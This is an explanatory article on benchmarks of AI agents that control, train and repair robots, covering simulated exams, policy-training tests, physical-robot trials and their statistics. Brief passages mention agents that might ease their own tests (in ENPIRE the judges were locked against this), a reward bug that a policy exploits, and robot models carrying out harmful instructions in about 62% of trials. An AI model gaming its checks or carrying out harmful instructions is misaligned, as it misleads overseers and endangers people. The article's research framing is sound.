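Agents failed at 66% of the stages that change a material, such as wiping or pouring, and at 45% of those that move the robot's body, such as walking. They failed at 38% of attempts to open a door or lid but only 3% of attempts to press something. However, these rates are poor guides to new tasks. Every failure in the painting suite, for example, counts as a material failure. When Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of stage types by difficulty on all suites but one, the ranking held in the remaining suite for only 55% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

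The difference between strong and weak agents is more consistent. The five weaker agents failed without making the necessary contact in 9% to 19% of the stages that required it, compared with 3% to 4% for the three leaders. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in CodeActionBench.

### The harness and the luck of one attempt

Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Wang and colleagues ran the three leading models in one another's harnesses on the 456 Standard tests. An asterisk marks each model's own harness.

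| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34%* | 22% | not run |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25%* | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24%* |

GPT-6 Astra scored 12 points lower in Claude Code than in Codex, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in both. GPT-6 Astra ranks first of the three in Codex and last in Claude Code. A model in another company's harness needs an adapter that translates its requests and changes some of its instructions, so the adapter may cause part of the drop. The main table ranks combinations of model and harness rather than models alone.

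Gemini 4 Argon did better in Codex than in its own harness, Antigravity CLI. When a content filter blocks one of the model's replies, Antigravity CLI ends the session, whereas Codex sends the request again.

Each agent attempted each test only once, so it is hard to tell which kinds of test each agent is good at. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solved 64 of the Standard tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, or 21% of its failures. In the near-repeat with the success announcement hidden, GPT-6 Astra itself solved about 18% of the failures that had a labelled stage. Much of the apparent difference in the models' strengths could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Total scores are steadier, since GPT-6 Astra scored 28% in the baseline and 31% in the near-repeat.

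### Writing a program when the clock runs

Anthropic decided in advance how its models could control a robot in each test, from setting motor torques to steering a pretrained policy. But in the exam, the agents choose their own approach. An AI agent read the logs of 1,489 randomly sampled attempts and labelled the approach behind each answer.

In the Standard setting, where the simulation waits for the model, 61% of attempts used direct control. With full access, 82% of attempts used code to control the robot, since the agent could calculate a motion from exact positions and test it before submitting. In the Realtime setting, 97% of attempts used code.

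GPT-6 Astra's badminton match, which it won 11–4, shows how an agent can act while the clock is running. The agent's program located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket without calling the model. Whenever play paused, the agent read the program's logs and revised the code.

Writing a program did not fully make up for the lost time. On the 54 tasks tested both ways, Gemini 4 Argon went from solving 15 with the simulation paused to 5 with it running, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from 10 to 4. GPT-6 Astra lost less, going from 23 to 17. In the Realtime setting, 63% of these tasks were not solved by any agent, compared with 50% in the Standard setting. Each task is worth almost two percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

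Resets were especially valuable in the Realtime setting. On the 50 Realtime tests in the controlled runs, they raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 30% to 64%, while exact state raised it only to 38%. With both, the rate reached 80%, close to the model's 84% on the same tasks in the Privileged setting. This may be because the agent used the extra episodes to debug its program, which could then react without waiting for the model.

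### A soccer match that only trained policies won

Only six of the 1,489 sampled attempts trained a policy. Few tests provided a graphics processor for training, but one soccer match had a version with a graphics processor and a version without. In both versions, the agent controlled two humanoid robots joint by joint and had up to four hours to beat a team that used a learned policy. The version with the processor also included a training library, copies of the match to practise in, and an example of training a walking policy. The counts below include runs from the harness comparison.

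| Setting | Graphics processor | Attempts | Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Standard | No | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Realtime | Yes | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Realtime | No | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Privileged | Yes | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Privileged | No | 8 | 0 | 3 |

In the Standard and Realtime settings, all four wins came from agents using policies they had trained. Without the processor, agents wrote walking programs by hand and lost or failed to finish every match. GPT-6 Astra played in the Standard setting both with and without the processor. With it, the agent trained policies for walking and ball control, combined them with hand-written tactics and won 10–8. Without it, the agent tuned a hand-written gait, its robots fell 59 times, and the match ended early at 3–13.

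In all five wins in the Privileged setting, the agent reused the opposing team's walking network, which came with the simulator. None of the winning agents used a policy it had trained itself.

The match shows that current agents can train a useful controller for a humanoid within four hours, at least in simulation, but it does not show that the processor was the deciding factor. The practice copies also allowed agents some of the repeated attempts that the Standard setting normally withholds, and the instructions pointed them towards training. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents with a processor but no example would have chosen to train a policy.

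## Tests of building, training and repairing robot software

In the Embodied First Exam's soccer match, agents could choose whether to train a policy. Other tests grade the engineering itself, which is closer to a robotics engineer's job than steering a gripper is. The agent submits a trained network, a controller, a mechanical design or a repaired program, and the test measures how a robot performs with it, nearly always in simulation.

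### How reward code becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the reward function scores each step of thousands of simulated attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. The trained network runs without the reward function, so a mistake in the reward code then affects the robot only through the behavior it learned.

Suppose an agent writes this reward for the wheeled robot that must stop 0.5 m from a wall:

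```python
def reward(before, now, speed):
    points = max(0, before - now)        # metres gained towards the wall
    if abs(now - 0.5) < 0.05 and speed < 0.01:
        points += 5                      # stopped in the right place, attempt ends
    return points
```

A robot that starts 3 m away and stops correctly earns 2.5 points for its progress and 5 for stopping, or 7.5 in total. But because of `max(0, ...)`, a robot loses no points for backing away. If an attempt lasts up to 60 seconds, a robot that rolls back and forth at 1 m/s approaches the wall half the time and earns about 30 points. Training will therefore favour rolling back and forth, and the reward curve will rise steadily as the robot learns to do it. Without `max(0, ...)`, backing away loses as many points as approaching gains, and stopping becomes the best strategy.

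Eureka, a 2023 system, had a language model write reward functions, trained a policy with each one, and used the training figures to guide the next version. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Digital to Physical* that such systems automated one well-defined part of the job and gave the model only text or reward values as feedback. The rolling robot would be visible in a video but not from a reward value alone.

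### EmboCoach-Bench

Lei and colleagues built EmboCoach-Bench, called RoboCoach-Bench in the later version of their paper, to test the whole job of developing a policy. Its 32 tasks come from four collections of simulated robot tasks. The agent starts from working code that leaves room for improvement in 21 tasks, and from a template without the core logic in the other 11. Some tasks use reinforcement learning, and others use imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The agent can edit files and run commands but cannot control the robot. The only score is the trained policy's success rate over 100 simulated attempts.

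The team's harness gives the agent three kinds of feedback: error messages when code doesn't run, training curves that show whether the network is learning, and a vision-language model's descriptions of videos of the finished policy. One description might be that the arm moves jerkily and knocks the object aside. A second agent then decides whether to continue from the latest version, return to the best one or start again.

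| Model | One attempt without feedback | With feedback and search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | 42% | 75% |
| GLM-4.6 | 27% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 16% | 53% |

The human-written code that came with the tasks averaged 60%. No model reached that in a single attempt, but six of the seven exceeded it with feedback. Programs that crash score zero, so part of the gain comes from ordinary debugging. Other first attempts ran but trained a bad policy. On a task where the arm only has to reach a given point, GPT-5.2's first version succeeded 10% of the time and its final version 100%.

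The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Lei and colleagues describe the supplied code as a strong expert reference, but it never succeeded on one peg-insertion task and succeeded only 12% of the time on a task of standing a peg upright. If one picks the best model for each task in hindsight, the agents' average rises to about 88%, but almost a third of that lead over the supplied code comes from the peg-insertion task and the two versions of the upright-peg task. An engineer would also have kept working after seeing a 0% success rate. Lei and colleagues warn against treating the supplied code as an upper limit on human ability.

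The best trained policy succeeded at peg insertion 94% of the time, while CaP-Agent0, which wrote programs to control the arm, never inserted its peg in CaP-Bench. The pegs, robots and available information differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but training gives an agent a way to handle contact that it may be unable to write down as rules. Training doesn't always work. The best result was 8% on a task that requires assembling a small frame and hanging a tool on it, and no agent matched the supplied code at pushing a T-shaped block into place.

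Lei and colleagues also removed parts of the harness on four imitation-learning tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5. The full harness averaged 61%. The average fell to 56% without the video descriptions, 52% without the search over earlier versions, and 50% without the error messages. Each average comes from 400 simulated attempts, so chance alone can produce differences of up to about 7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The benefit of the video descriptions is therefore plausible but uncertain. The choice of harness made a larger difference. On 45 similar tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 59% in the team's harness and between 8% and 38% in three others.

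### Anthropic's quadruped test

EmboCoach-Bench covers one generation of models, while Anthropic has run a narrower test on successive Claude models. The model must train a simulated four-legged robot to perform well on a control task within a limited training budget. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic says the test requires understanding both machine learning and the physics of locomotion. It was one of several tests Anthropic used to judge whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher.

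Anthropic reports only the easier variants. One is missing the training algorithm's settings, and another is missing the reward function. The threshold comes from an expert's solution. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the threshold as a score of 12, which it estimates represents four hours of human work.

| Model | Date of card | Best score | Best score divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
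| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reported in May 2025 | Not given | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not given | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not given | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 19.48 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20.96 | 1.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 30.87 | 2.57 |

The last two scores come from *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's evaluations. The May 2025 card gives scores only relative to the threshold, so the last column is based on the assumption that the threshold was also 12 then.

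Best scores depend on luck and on the number of runs, so the typical run is more informative. For example, an early version of Sonnet 4 had a best score of about 1, while the released model's best was 0.35. Opus 4 crossed the threshold once but usually stayed well below it, whereas Opus 4.5's median run was above it in both reported variants. Within about six months, Claude models went from occasionally matching the expert's solution to usually beating it.

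By the time of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic considered this group of tests saturated or nearly so, and listed the results only for completeness. It continued to run the quadruped test on later models, at least through Mythos Preview. Scores can rise past the threshold, but the cards don't explain how a robot that scores 30 moves differently from one that scores 20. The higher-scoring robot might be faster or steadier, or it might use a gait that earns more reward but would make it fall over on a real floor. The test is useful for tracking one skill in simulation because Anthropic has repeated it across several models, which developers rarely do with robot-control tasks. Published research documents that skill thoroughly.

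### A wider exam for robot engineers

*RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 51 simulated tasks in four areas. In interactive control, agents operate robots or build tools for other agents. In policy learning, they train networks. In perception and estimation, they write software that locates objects or clears a bin of parts. In mechanical design, they design hardware and the code that drives it. Every task has a time-limited development phase and a separate evaluation under conditions the agent hasn't seen.

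The team tested 11 combinations of model and harness. The table lists the five best, with area scores calculated from the published results. The other six scored between 16 and 29 overall.

| Area | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive control | 35 | 82 | 67 | 51 | 46 | 22 |
| Policy learning | 9 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 58 | 61 |
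| Perception and estimation | 5 | 82 | 65 | 39 | 40 | 31 |
| Mechanical design | 2 | 58 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 42 |
| Overall | 51 | 73 | 64 | 53 | 49 | 39 |

These numbers are points out of 100, not success rates, and each task has its own formula. In the bin-clearing task, a robot with a magnet must move 12 to 16 loose steel brackets onto a conveyor, one at a time. Claude Fable 5.1's program was the fastest, at 14.6 brackets a minute, but it left 13% of the brackets in the bin. GPT-6 Astra's program moved 9.2 a minute and cleared every bin. Astra scored 93 and Fable scored 69 because the formula heavily rewards finishing the job. A factory that already employs someone to pick up leftover brackets might prefer the faster program.

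The overall score averages the four areas, so the two design tasks together count as much as the 35 control tasks together. Each system has only one reported run per task. GPT-6 Astra's nine-point lead over Fable 5.1 comes mainly from control and perception, where agents have to interpret images and respond to what happened. In policy learning, the area closest to ordinary machine-learning work, the three leaders are practically tied and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fairly close behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs an average of 40 cents per task across the whole benchmark, compared with 39 dollars for GPT-6 Astra.

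The benchmark also includes three recent Claude models in the same harness, Claude Code. Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scored 24 overall. Opus 5, from July, scored 53, and Fable 5.1, from September, scored 64. The exact differences are uncertain because the scores come from single runs, but a rise from 24 to 53 across 51 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that increase came from control, perception and the training of humanoid controllers.

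In one group of control tasks, the agent produces tools instead of movements. It practises on three kitchen tasks and writes a set of functions and a manual. Five new agents then each attempt a different kitchen task with only those materials, and their results determine the first agent's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 86 and Fable 5.1 scored 75. In the kitchen tasks that agents performed themselves, ready-made functions for perception and grasping helped most of the models, but GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, gained little from them and sometimes did worse with them. Fu and colleagues had also found in CaP-Bench that such functions helped weaker models more.

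### A base that must hold three arms

In one of the two design tasks, the agent has two hours to design a wheeled base that can carry any of three commercial robot arms without being changed. The wheels and battery are fixed, and the agent builds the frame from a catalogue of aluminium profiles. The agent also writes a controller that drives the robot up to a shelf, moves the arm to each of 12 points and holds it there, first with a 1 kg load and then with 2 kg.

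A light, compact base earns more design points but makes the robot more likely to tip over. A robot on wheels tips when the combined centre of mass of its base, arm and load moves outside the area between the wheels. Suppose the arm weighs 18 kg with its centre of mass 0.4 m in front of the middle of the base, the load is 2 kg at 0.9 m, and the front wheels touch the floor at 0.25 m. With a 30 kg base, the combined centre of mass is (18 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9) / 50 = 0.18 m forward, so the robot stands. With a 10 kg base, it is 9 / 30 = 0.30 m forward, so the robot falls towards the shelf.

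Points come from five groups of checks, and each check counts only the worst result from the three arms. GPT-6 Astra's base, the best of the 11, scored as follows.

| Check | Points available | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Valid structure | 15 | 15.0 |
| Size, weight and materials | 35 | 21.2 |
| Stability at rest | 15 | 0 |
| Stability in motion | 20 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the shelf | 15 | 13.8 |
| Total | 100 | 61.3 |

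All 11 systems scored zero for stability at rest, though most produced a valid structure. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents can meet the visible requirements and still miss how those requirements interact under load. The instructions mentioned stability but not how the judge would test it.

The zeros need careful reading, however, because a base that is stable with two arms but not with the third scores zero. GPT-6 Astra also earned 92% of the points for reaching the shelf, which a robot that tipped over would not have earned. Its base therefore seems to have stayed upright in use but lacked the safety margin that the separate test required. A score for the team's own reference design would show how demanding that margin is, but the breakdown does not include one. The zeros are easier to interpret for the six systems whose robots earned no points at the shelf.

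The scoring rule can greatly affect a model's result. Claude Opus 4.8's base had the best stability in motion of all 11, and its points add up to about 42. But it scored 15 because it failed a basic structural check, which caps the score at 15.

### Good at the practice test

The policy-learning tasks show how far an agent can trust its own testing. In one group of tasks, the agent has four hours and a powerful graphics processor to develop a small vision-language-action model. During development, it can send its policy to an evaluation service that returns a success rate. It submits a single Python file, which the judge uses to retrain the network from scratch, in about half an hour, before testing the result on hundreds of attempts.

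The service helped, since in 29 of 36 sessions the submitted version beat the first one the agent had evaluated. When the final test resembled the practice test, final and practice scores differed by less than 5 points. In the robustness versions, where the final test included disturbances the agent had never seen, final scores fell below practice scores by 19 points on one collection of tasks and by 41 on the other. Some agents had invented disturbances to practise on, but none of them eliminated the drop. Both tests ran in simulation, so the drop doesn't include any further loss from moving to a real robot.

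Agents did better on a task where they knew roughly what to prepare for. They had to train a simulated humanoid to copy 20-second recordings of dancing, fighting, running and getting up after a fall. The judge then changed the robot's physics, delayed its signals and pushed it. Fable 5.1's robots lasted through every test. GPT-6 Astra's lasted through 98.7% of the testing time, but their position errors were smaller, averaging about 3 cm. The agents were given a working example of a training method for this task, whereas in the vision-language-action task they had to write the training code and choose the network themselves.

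### Repairs, and what a passing test leaves open

Engineers spend much of their time working on existing code. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for this work, gives a model a bug report and the surrounding code, then uses unit tests to check the repair. Li and colleagues list several attempts to do the same for robots, including RoboBugBench. These tests are useful because a robot program that crashes can't move anything. But a unit test, like the mock sensor in the wheeled-robot example, doesn't check the resulting movement.

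Suppose a program that plans a robot arm's path as a list of timed positions crashes when the list has only one entry. An agent repairs it by returning that entry unchanged, and the test passes because the function now returns a valid list. If the position is 40° from the joint's current position and its time is 0.1 s, the path requires the joint to turn at 400° per second. Depending on the robot, the arm will stop with a fault, arrive late or swing dangerously fast. The test would have caught this only if it also checked speeds.

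EmboCoach-Bench tests repairs more strictly, because the edited code has to produce a policy that works. In one logged run, the agent fixed how the program evaluated its policy, repaired checkpoint saving, smoothed the robot's actions, and made many changes to the training. A unit test could have confirmed the first two fixes, but only running the policy could show whether smoother actions helped the robot or made it too slow to react.

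Lei and colleagues went further by using physical arms. Their agents adjusted the training of vision-language-action models and received video from the real robot. For two tasks, most of the training data came from simulation. The agent's policy for putting a banana on a plate succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and in 4 of 10 real attempts, and its policy for stacking cubes succeeded 51% of the time in simulation and in 5 of 10 real attempts. The human-engineered policies each succeeded in 3 of 10 real attempts. For two other tasks, the policies were trained only on real data. The agent's policies succeeded in 15 and 18 of 18 attempts, compared with 11 and 15 for the human-engineered ones. The agent's policies did better on all four tasks, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. ENPIRE, another 2026 system, runs the whole cycle of training and improvement on physical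 robots.

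## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots avoid the sim-to-real gap, but robot time and resets make them expensive, so physical studies usually run far fewer trials than simulated ones. Three projects from 2026 each tested a different control approach. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, tested a language model that directed robot arms during the trial. The company reported a score of 97%, which includes credit for unfinished tasks. The ACE-CaP Team reported 92% for programs that a coding agent had written beforehand. Researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley had coding agents train controllers on up to eight robot stations, and reported 99% with up to eight tries allowed.

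### A model that directs the arms

Robocurve's trials take their name from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark made by university researchers. It has 42 simulated tasks, which Zhang and colleagues used to test GPT-6 Astra, and 18 tasks on physical robots, six for each of three types of robot.

The choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated ranking, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes this to tasks that need general knowledge more than dexterity, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. GPT-6 Astra did very well on those tasks but struggled with precise movements, while the best specialised models had the opposite strengths. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

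In November 2026, Robocurve published results from its physical trials, called RoboDojo-RC. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, made 120 attempts at Tier 1 tasks, the six easiest of 18, in each of two harnesses. It averaged 97% in Codex and 66% in Inspect Robots, an open-source harness that Robocurve wrote.

Both numbers are progress scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks. A robot that picks up a pen and lines up the cap, but never pushes the cap on, can earn partial credit in every trial and still have a success rate of zero. The actual success rate for capping a pen was 60%, or 12 of 20 trials. An average progress score of 97% could come from a few complete failures among many perfect trials, or from many trials that each fell slightly short. The 97% also covers only Tier 1, the easiest third of the tasks, and leaves little room there to measure better models.

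Robocurve doesn't develop the models it tests, unlike Anthropic in Project Fetch. Y Combinator's company profile, *Robocurve*, describes it as a two-person public benefit corporation, founded in 2026, that publishes its software and invites developers to have their models and robots evaluated. The company therefore benefits if people value such evaluations, but it has no obvious reason to make its own harness look worse than Codex.

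### What 12 successes in 20 can establish

The 60% for pen capping is an estimate, because another 20 trials would probably give a different count. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result. Wilson's method is a common choice for small numbers of trials. If *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* the number of trials, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

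For 12 successes in 20 trials, *p* is 0.6 and *z*²/*n* is 0.192. The middle of the interval is (0.6 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.584, and the distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.012 + 0.0024)/1.192 = 0.197. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is therefore about 39% to 78%. Because this range includes 50%, a buyer cannot tell from these 20 trials whether the robot caps pens more often than not.

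A more cautious method, called the exact method, gives a somewhat wider range of 36% to 81%. Neither method accounts for a badly chosen task, a faulty judge or a robot that wears out during the test.

A model's score in trials on a physical robot partly depends on the condition of the hardware. In September, Robocurve ran 300 trials to test whether robot models carry out harmful instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, 25 of them ended because an arm overheated. Robocurve kept these trials in its results and scored 22 of them as failed attempts by the model. Excluding the overheated trials raises GPT-6 Astra's completion rate slightly, from 61.9% to 64.5%.

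### One model, two sets of controls

Robocurve also examined how the harness affects a robot's performance. Using physical arms, Astra had to stand three bottles upright, ten times with the original controls and ten times with modified ones. The original controls required a new reply from the model for each command. In the modified version, the model used tools written in Codex that could change the speed of a movement and send several commands from one reply. Laurente-Ticong reports the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

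| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 min | 4 min |
| Average model cost per attempt | 164.34 dollars | 12.72 dollars |

If the controls made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success this large, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the Wilson interval for the success rate is 24% to 76% with the original controls and 72% to 100% with the modified ones. Both conditions had the same limit on model calls, so a model that sent several commands per reply could make more movements before reaching it. This may account for some of the extra successes.

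The cost fell by a factor of 13, more than the time did. One possible reason is that providers charge for language models by the token (a word or part of a word), and a harness often resends the earlier messages and images with each call. Suppose every call adds 10,000 tokens to this history. Over 100 calls, the model receives 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50 million tokens. Over 25 calls, it receives 3.25 million, so a quarter of the calls costs about one sixteenth as much.

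The bill also depends on whether the provider has stored, or cached, the repeated part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 cents per million cached ones. In the example, 100 calls would cost about 404 dollars without caching and 28 dollars if OpenAI cached all the repeated tokens. Two harnesses that move a robot in exactly the same way could therefore differ greatly in cost.

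### Speed and cost against a learned policy

Even with the better controls, the robot took four minutes to stand up three bottles. One reason is that the robot had to wait for each answer from the model, which is the usual weakness of direct control. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* adds that the model is too large to run on the robot, so the robot would lose its controller if the internet connection dropped.

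A learned policy small enough to run on a nearby computer can choose new actions many times a second, and its owner pays no provider for each attempt. The owner does have to pay beforehand to collect demonstrations and train the network. At 12.72 dollars an attempt, a thousand bottle trials with Astra would cost 12,720 dollars in model fees. A person who needs the task done once may prefer the language model, but a factory that repeats it all day would probably do better to train a policy, if the policy works.

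Open policies often don't work on tasks they haven't been trained for. In Robocurve's September trials, MolmoAct2, an open-source vision-language-action model from the Allen Institute for AI, completed 6 of the 71 tasks it attempted. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97. Robocurve chose those tasks to test refusals, so they are a poor sample of useful work. A policy trained for one of them might also have done much better. Still, the comparison shows why people use a controller like GPT-6 Astra even though it is slow and expensive.

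### Programs that run without the model

With code to control, a language model can develop a program once, and the robot can then rerun it without anyone paying for the model again. In *ACE-CaP-0*, a preprint from 12 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 developed one program for each of eight tasks on a pair of robot arms with three cameras. The team then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times. During these trials, the programs could still use camera images to adjust the arms' movements, but neither the coding agent nor a person took part.

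| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Mean time | Output tokens during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a charger into a socket | 30 | 1.65 min | 1.09 million |
| Put scattered chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.12 min | 0.75 million |
| Nest several cups | 28 | 1.58 min | 0.95 million |
| Turn a parcel to a given orientation | 28 | 0.97 min | 1.07 million |
| Put flower stems in a vase | 27 | 1.37 min | 0.92 million |
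| Hold a bottle and remove its cap | 27 | 2.23 min | 1.17 million |
| Put a pair of shoes in a box | 27 | 2.27 min | 1.87 million |
| Pack bags of bread in a box | 25 | 1.93 min | 2.14 million |

Of the 240 trials, 221 (92.1%) succeeded. This figure counts only full successes, so it is a stricter measure than Robocurve's progress scores. The agent produced about 10 million output tokens while developing the eight programs, and running them again requires no further output tokens.

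The times are hard to judge without a comparison. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) points out that the team did not run the same tasks with a model in the loop, so the study can't show how much time the frozen programs saved. The study doesn't give times for people either. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as humans, but notes that a robot working 20 hours a day can make up for much of the difference.

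### What help the agent had

The programs ran on their own, but the agent had human help in developing them. It could ask a person to demonstrate the task by moving the robot's arms by hand. Each demonstration gave it a video, the path of both arms and the joint angles at important moments. For the bread, these angles recorded where the gripper had to be to catch the plastic wrapper when it closed. For the shoes, they recorded how one arm should pass a shoe to the other. The agent could also build a simulator to test part of a program.

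People reset the scene for the agent's own trials at most ten times per task. Resets for demonstrations did not count towards this limit, nor did runs the robot could do without human help. The reported development costs also leave out the effort of giving demonstrations, which the team says future studies should include. The 92% therefore reflects what an agent can achieve with a person willing to give demonstrations, and is not directly comparable to the score of an agent that receives only a task description.

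To choose this method, the team had the agent develop a charger-insertion program under six sets of conditions. All six had the same limit on human resets during physical trials, and the team tested each finished program 30 times.

| Help during development | Successes in 30 trials | Development time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 | 5.9 h | 0.86 million |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 22 | 3.8 h | 0.75 million |
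| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 26 | 3.7 h | 0.73 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations at the start | 16 | 7.2 h | 1.16 million |
| Demonstrations at the start, then practice in simulation only | 0 | 3.5 h | 1.86 million |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation on request | 30 | 2.6 h | 1.09 million |

A video of human hands shows the order of the steps, but the agent must still work out how a gripper could make the same movements. A demonstration with the robot's own arms gives the agent those movements as numbers, which it can adapt in its code.

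The agent that practised only in simulation failed every physical trial. Its program could not grasp the plug, so it never reached the insertion. The simulated camera images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind regions at close range. The program apparently depended on measurements the real camera did not provide. When the agent could switch between simulation and the robot, it could discover such a mismatch early and still test risky changes in simulation.

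However, the team ran each development condition only once. Thirty trials give a fair idea of how reliable a finished program is, but they all test the same program, and the agent might have written a better or worse one if it had started again. The poor result with all guidance at the start, for instance, could come from the timing of the guidance or from one unlucky choice early in the run. The complete failure after simulated practice is more informative because the team found a plausible physical cause.

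The best charger program also seems to be the one in the eight-task results, since both have 30 successes and the same token count. So the team partly selected its method on a task that later counted towards the total. Without that task, the result is 191 of 210 (91%), so the effect on the overall score is small.

### Why 240 trials may count for fewer

Wilson's method gives an interval of about 88% to 95% for the success rate, based on 221 successes in 240 trials. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. But the 240 trials come in eight groups of 30, and all the trials in a group share a program, a task and a set of objects. If the bread program aims slightly too high, many of its 30 trials can fail for that reason.

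In an extreme case, each program would either always work or always fail. The other 29 trials of each program would then add nothing to the first, and 240 trials would provide only as much evidence about the method as eight. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe the similarity within groups by a correlation, *r*, and divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per group, to estimate the equivalent number of independent trials. With 30 trials per task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 240 trials would provide as much evidence as about 62 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 83% to 97%.

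The results show little sign of such clustering. Successes per task range from 25 to 30, about as much variation as chance would produce if all eight programs had the same true success rate. But eight tasks are too few to rule out moderate clustering, and the team did not pick them at random from everything a pair of robot arms might do. The interval describes these eight programs on this equipment, so it can't be used to predict how well the agent would do on a ninth task or whether the charger program would work with another plug in another room. The same caution applies to Robocurve's 120 trials per harness, which cover only six tasks.

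Epoch AI considers transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main obstacle to useful robots, and advises against assuming transfer unless a study demonstrates it. Running the frozen programs with different cups, lighting and shoes would test transfer more directly than another 240 trials of the same kind.

### Agents that train on physical robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia and its partner universities had AI agents develop and train robot controllers through repeated experiments on real hardware. Relying on a person to reset the scene and judge every attempt would soon limit such work, so the agents first automated both tasks with human help.

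To build a judge, an agent received a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and wrote a program to tell them apart. For inserting a pin into a 4 mm hole, the program combined the camera's view of the pin with the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. For threading a zip tie, it checked two camera views, because the strap could look in place from one side when it was not. The agents also wrote reset routines, such as one that pulls a graphics card out of its socket and returns it to the starting position. The researchers then locked these programs so the agents could not make the test easier later.

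After that, the agents worked without human help. They read research papers, changed the training code, ran the new controller and examined videos and logs of the failures. They could train a network on demonstrations, use reinforcement learning, write explicit rules, or combine these methods. When the task was to cut a zip tie, code first moved the robot's hand above the scissors. An agent had found this approach in simulation, where it helped a vision-language-action model grasp objects.

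The reset routines often return the robot to the start of the hardest step, for example with the pin already in the gripper and above the hole. This saves robot time and gives the agent more practice on that step. But a success from that position shows only that the robot can insert a pin it is already holding, not that it can find one and pick it up.

### What 99% means with eight tries

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% on tasks that include inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target without gripping it. The robot gets up to eight tries at a task, and the result counts as a success if any of them works. A controller that succeeds on only 44% of its individual tries could therefore reach 99%, because the chance of at least one success in eight independent tries would be 1 − 0.56⁸.

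Each new try in these trials starts from the state in which the last one ended, so the tries are not independent. A robot that has pushed the block too far can push it back, but a jammed pin may make the next try harder. Xiao and colleagues consider recovery part of the skill. That is reasonable when another try takes a few seconds, but less so when a failed try can bend a pin or crack a circuit board. A separate success rate for the first try would let readers see how much of a robot's success depends on retrying.

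For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. Fifty successes in 50 planned trials would give a Wilson interval of 93% to 100%. The evidence is weaker if an agent keeps testing new versions until one passes. A controller with a true success rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row, so an agent that tests many such controllers is likely to find one that passes by luck. Running a fresh set of trials after the agent has stopped would remove this bias.

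### Push-T in simulation and on the table

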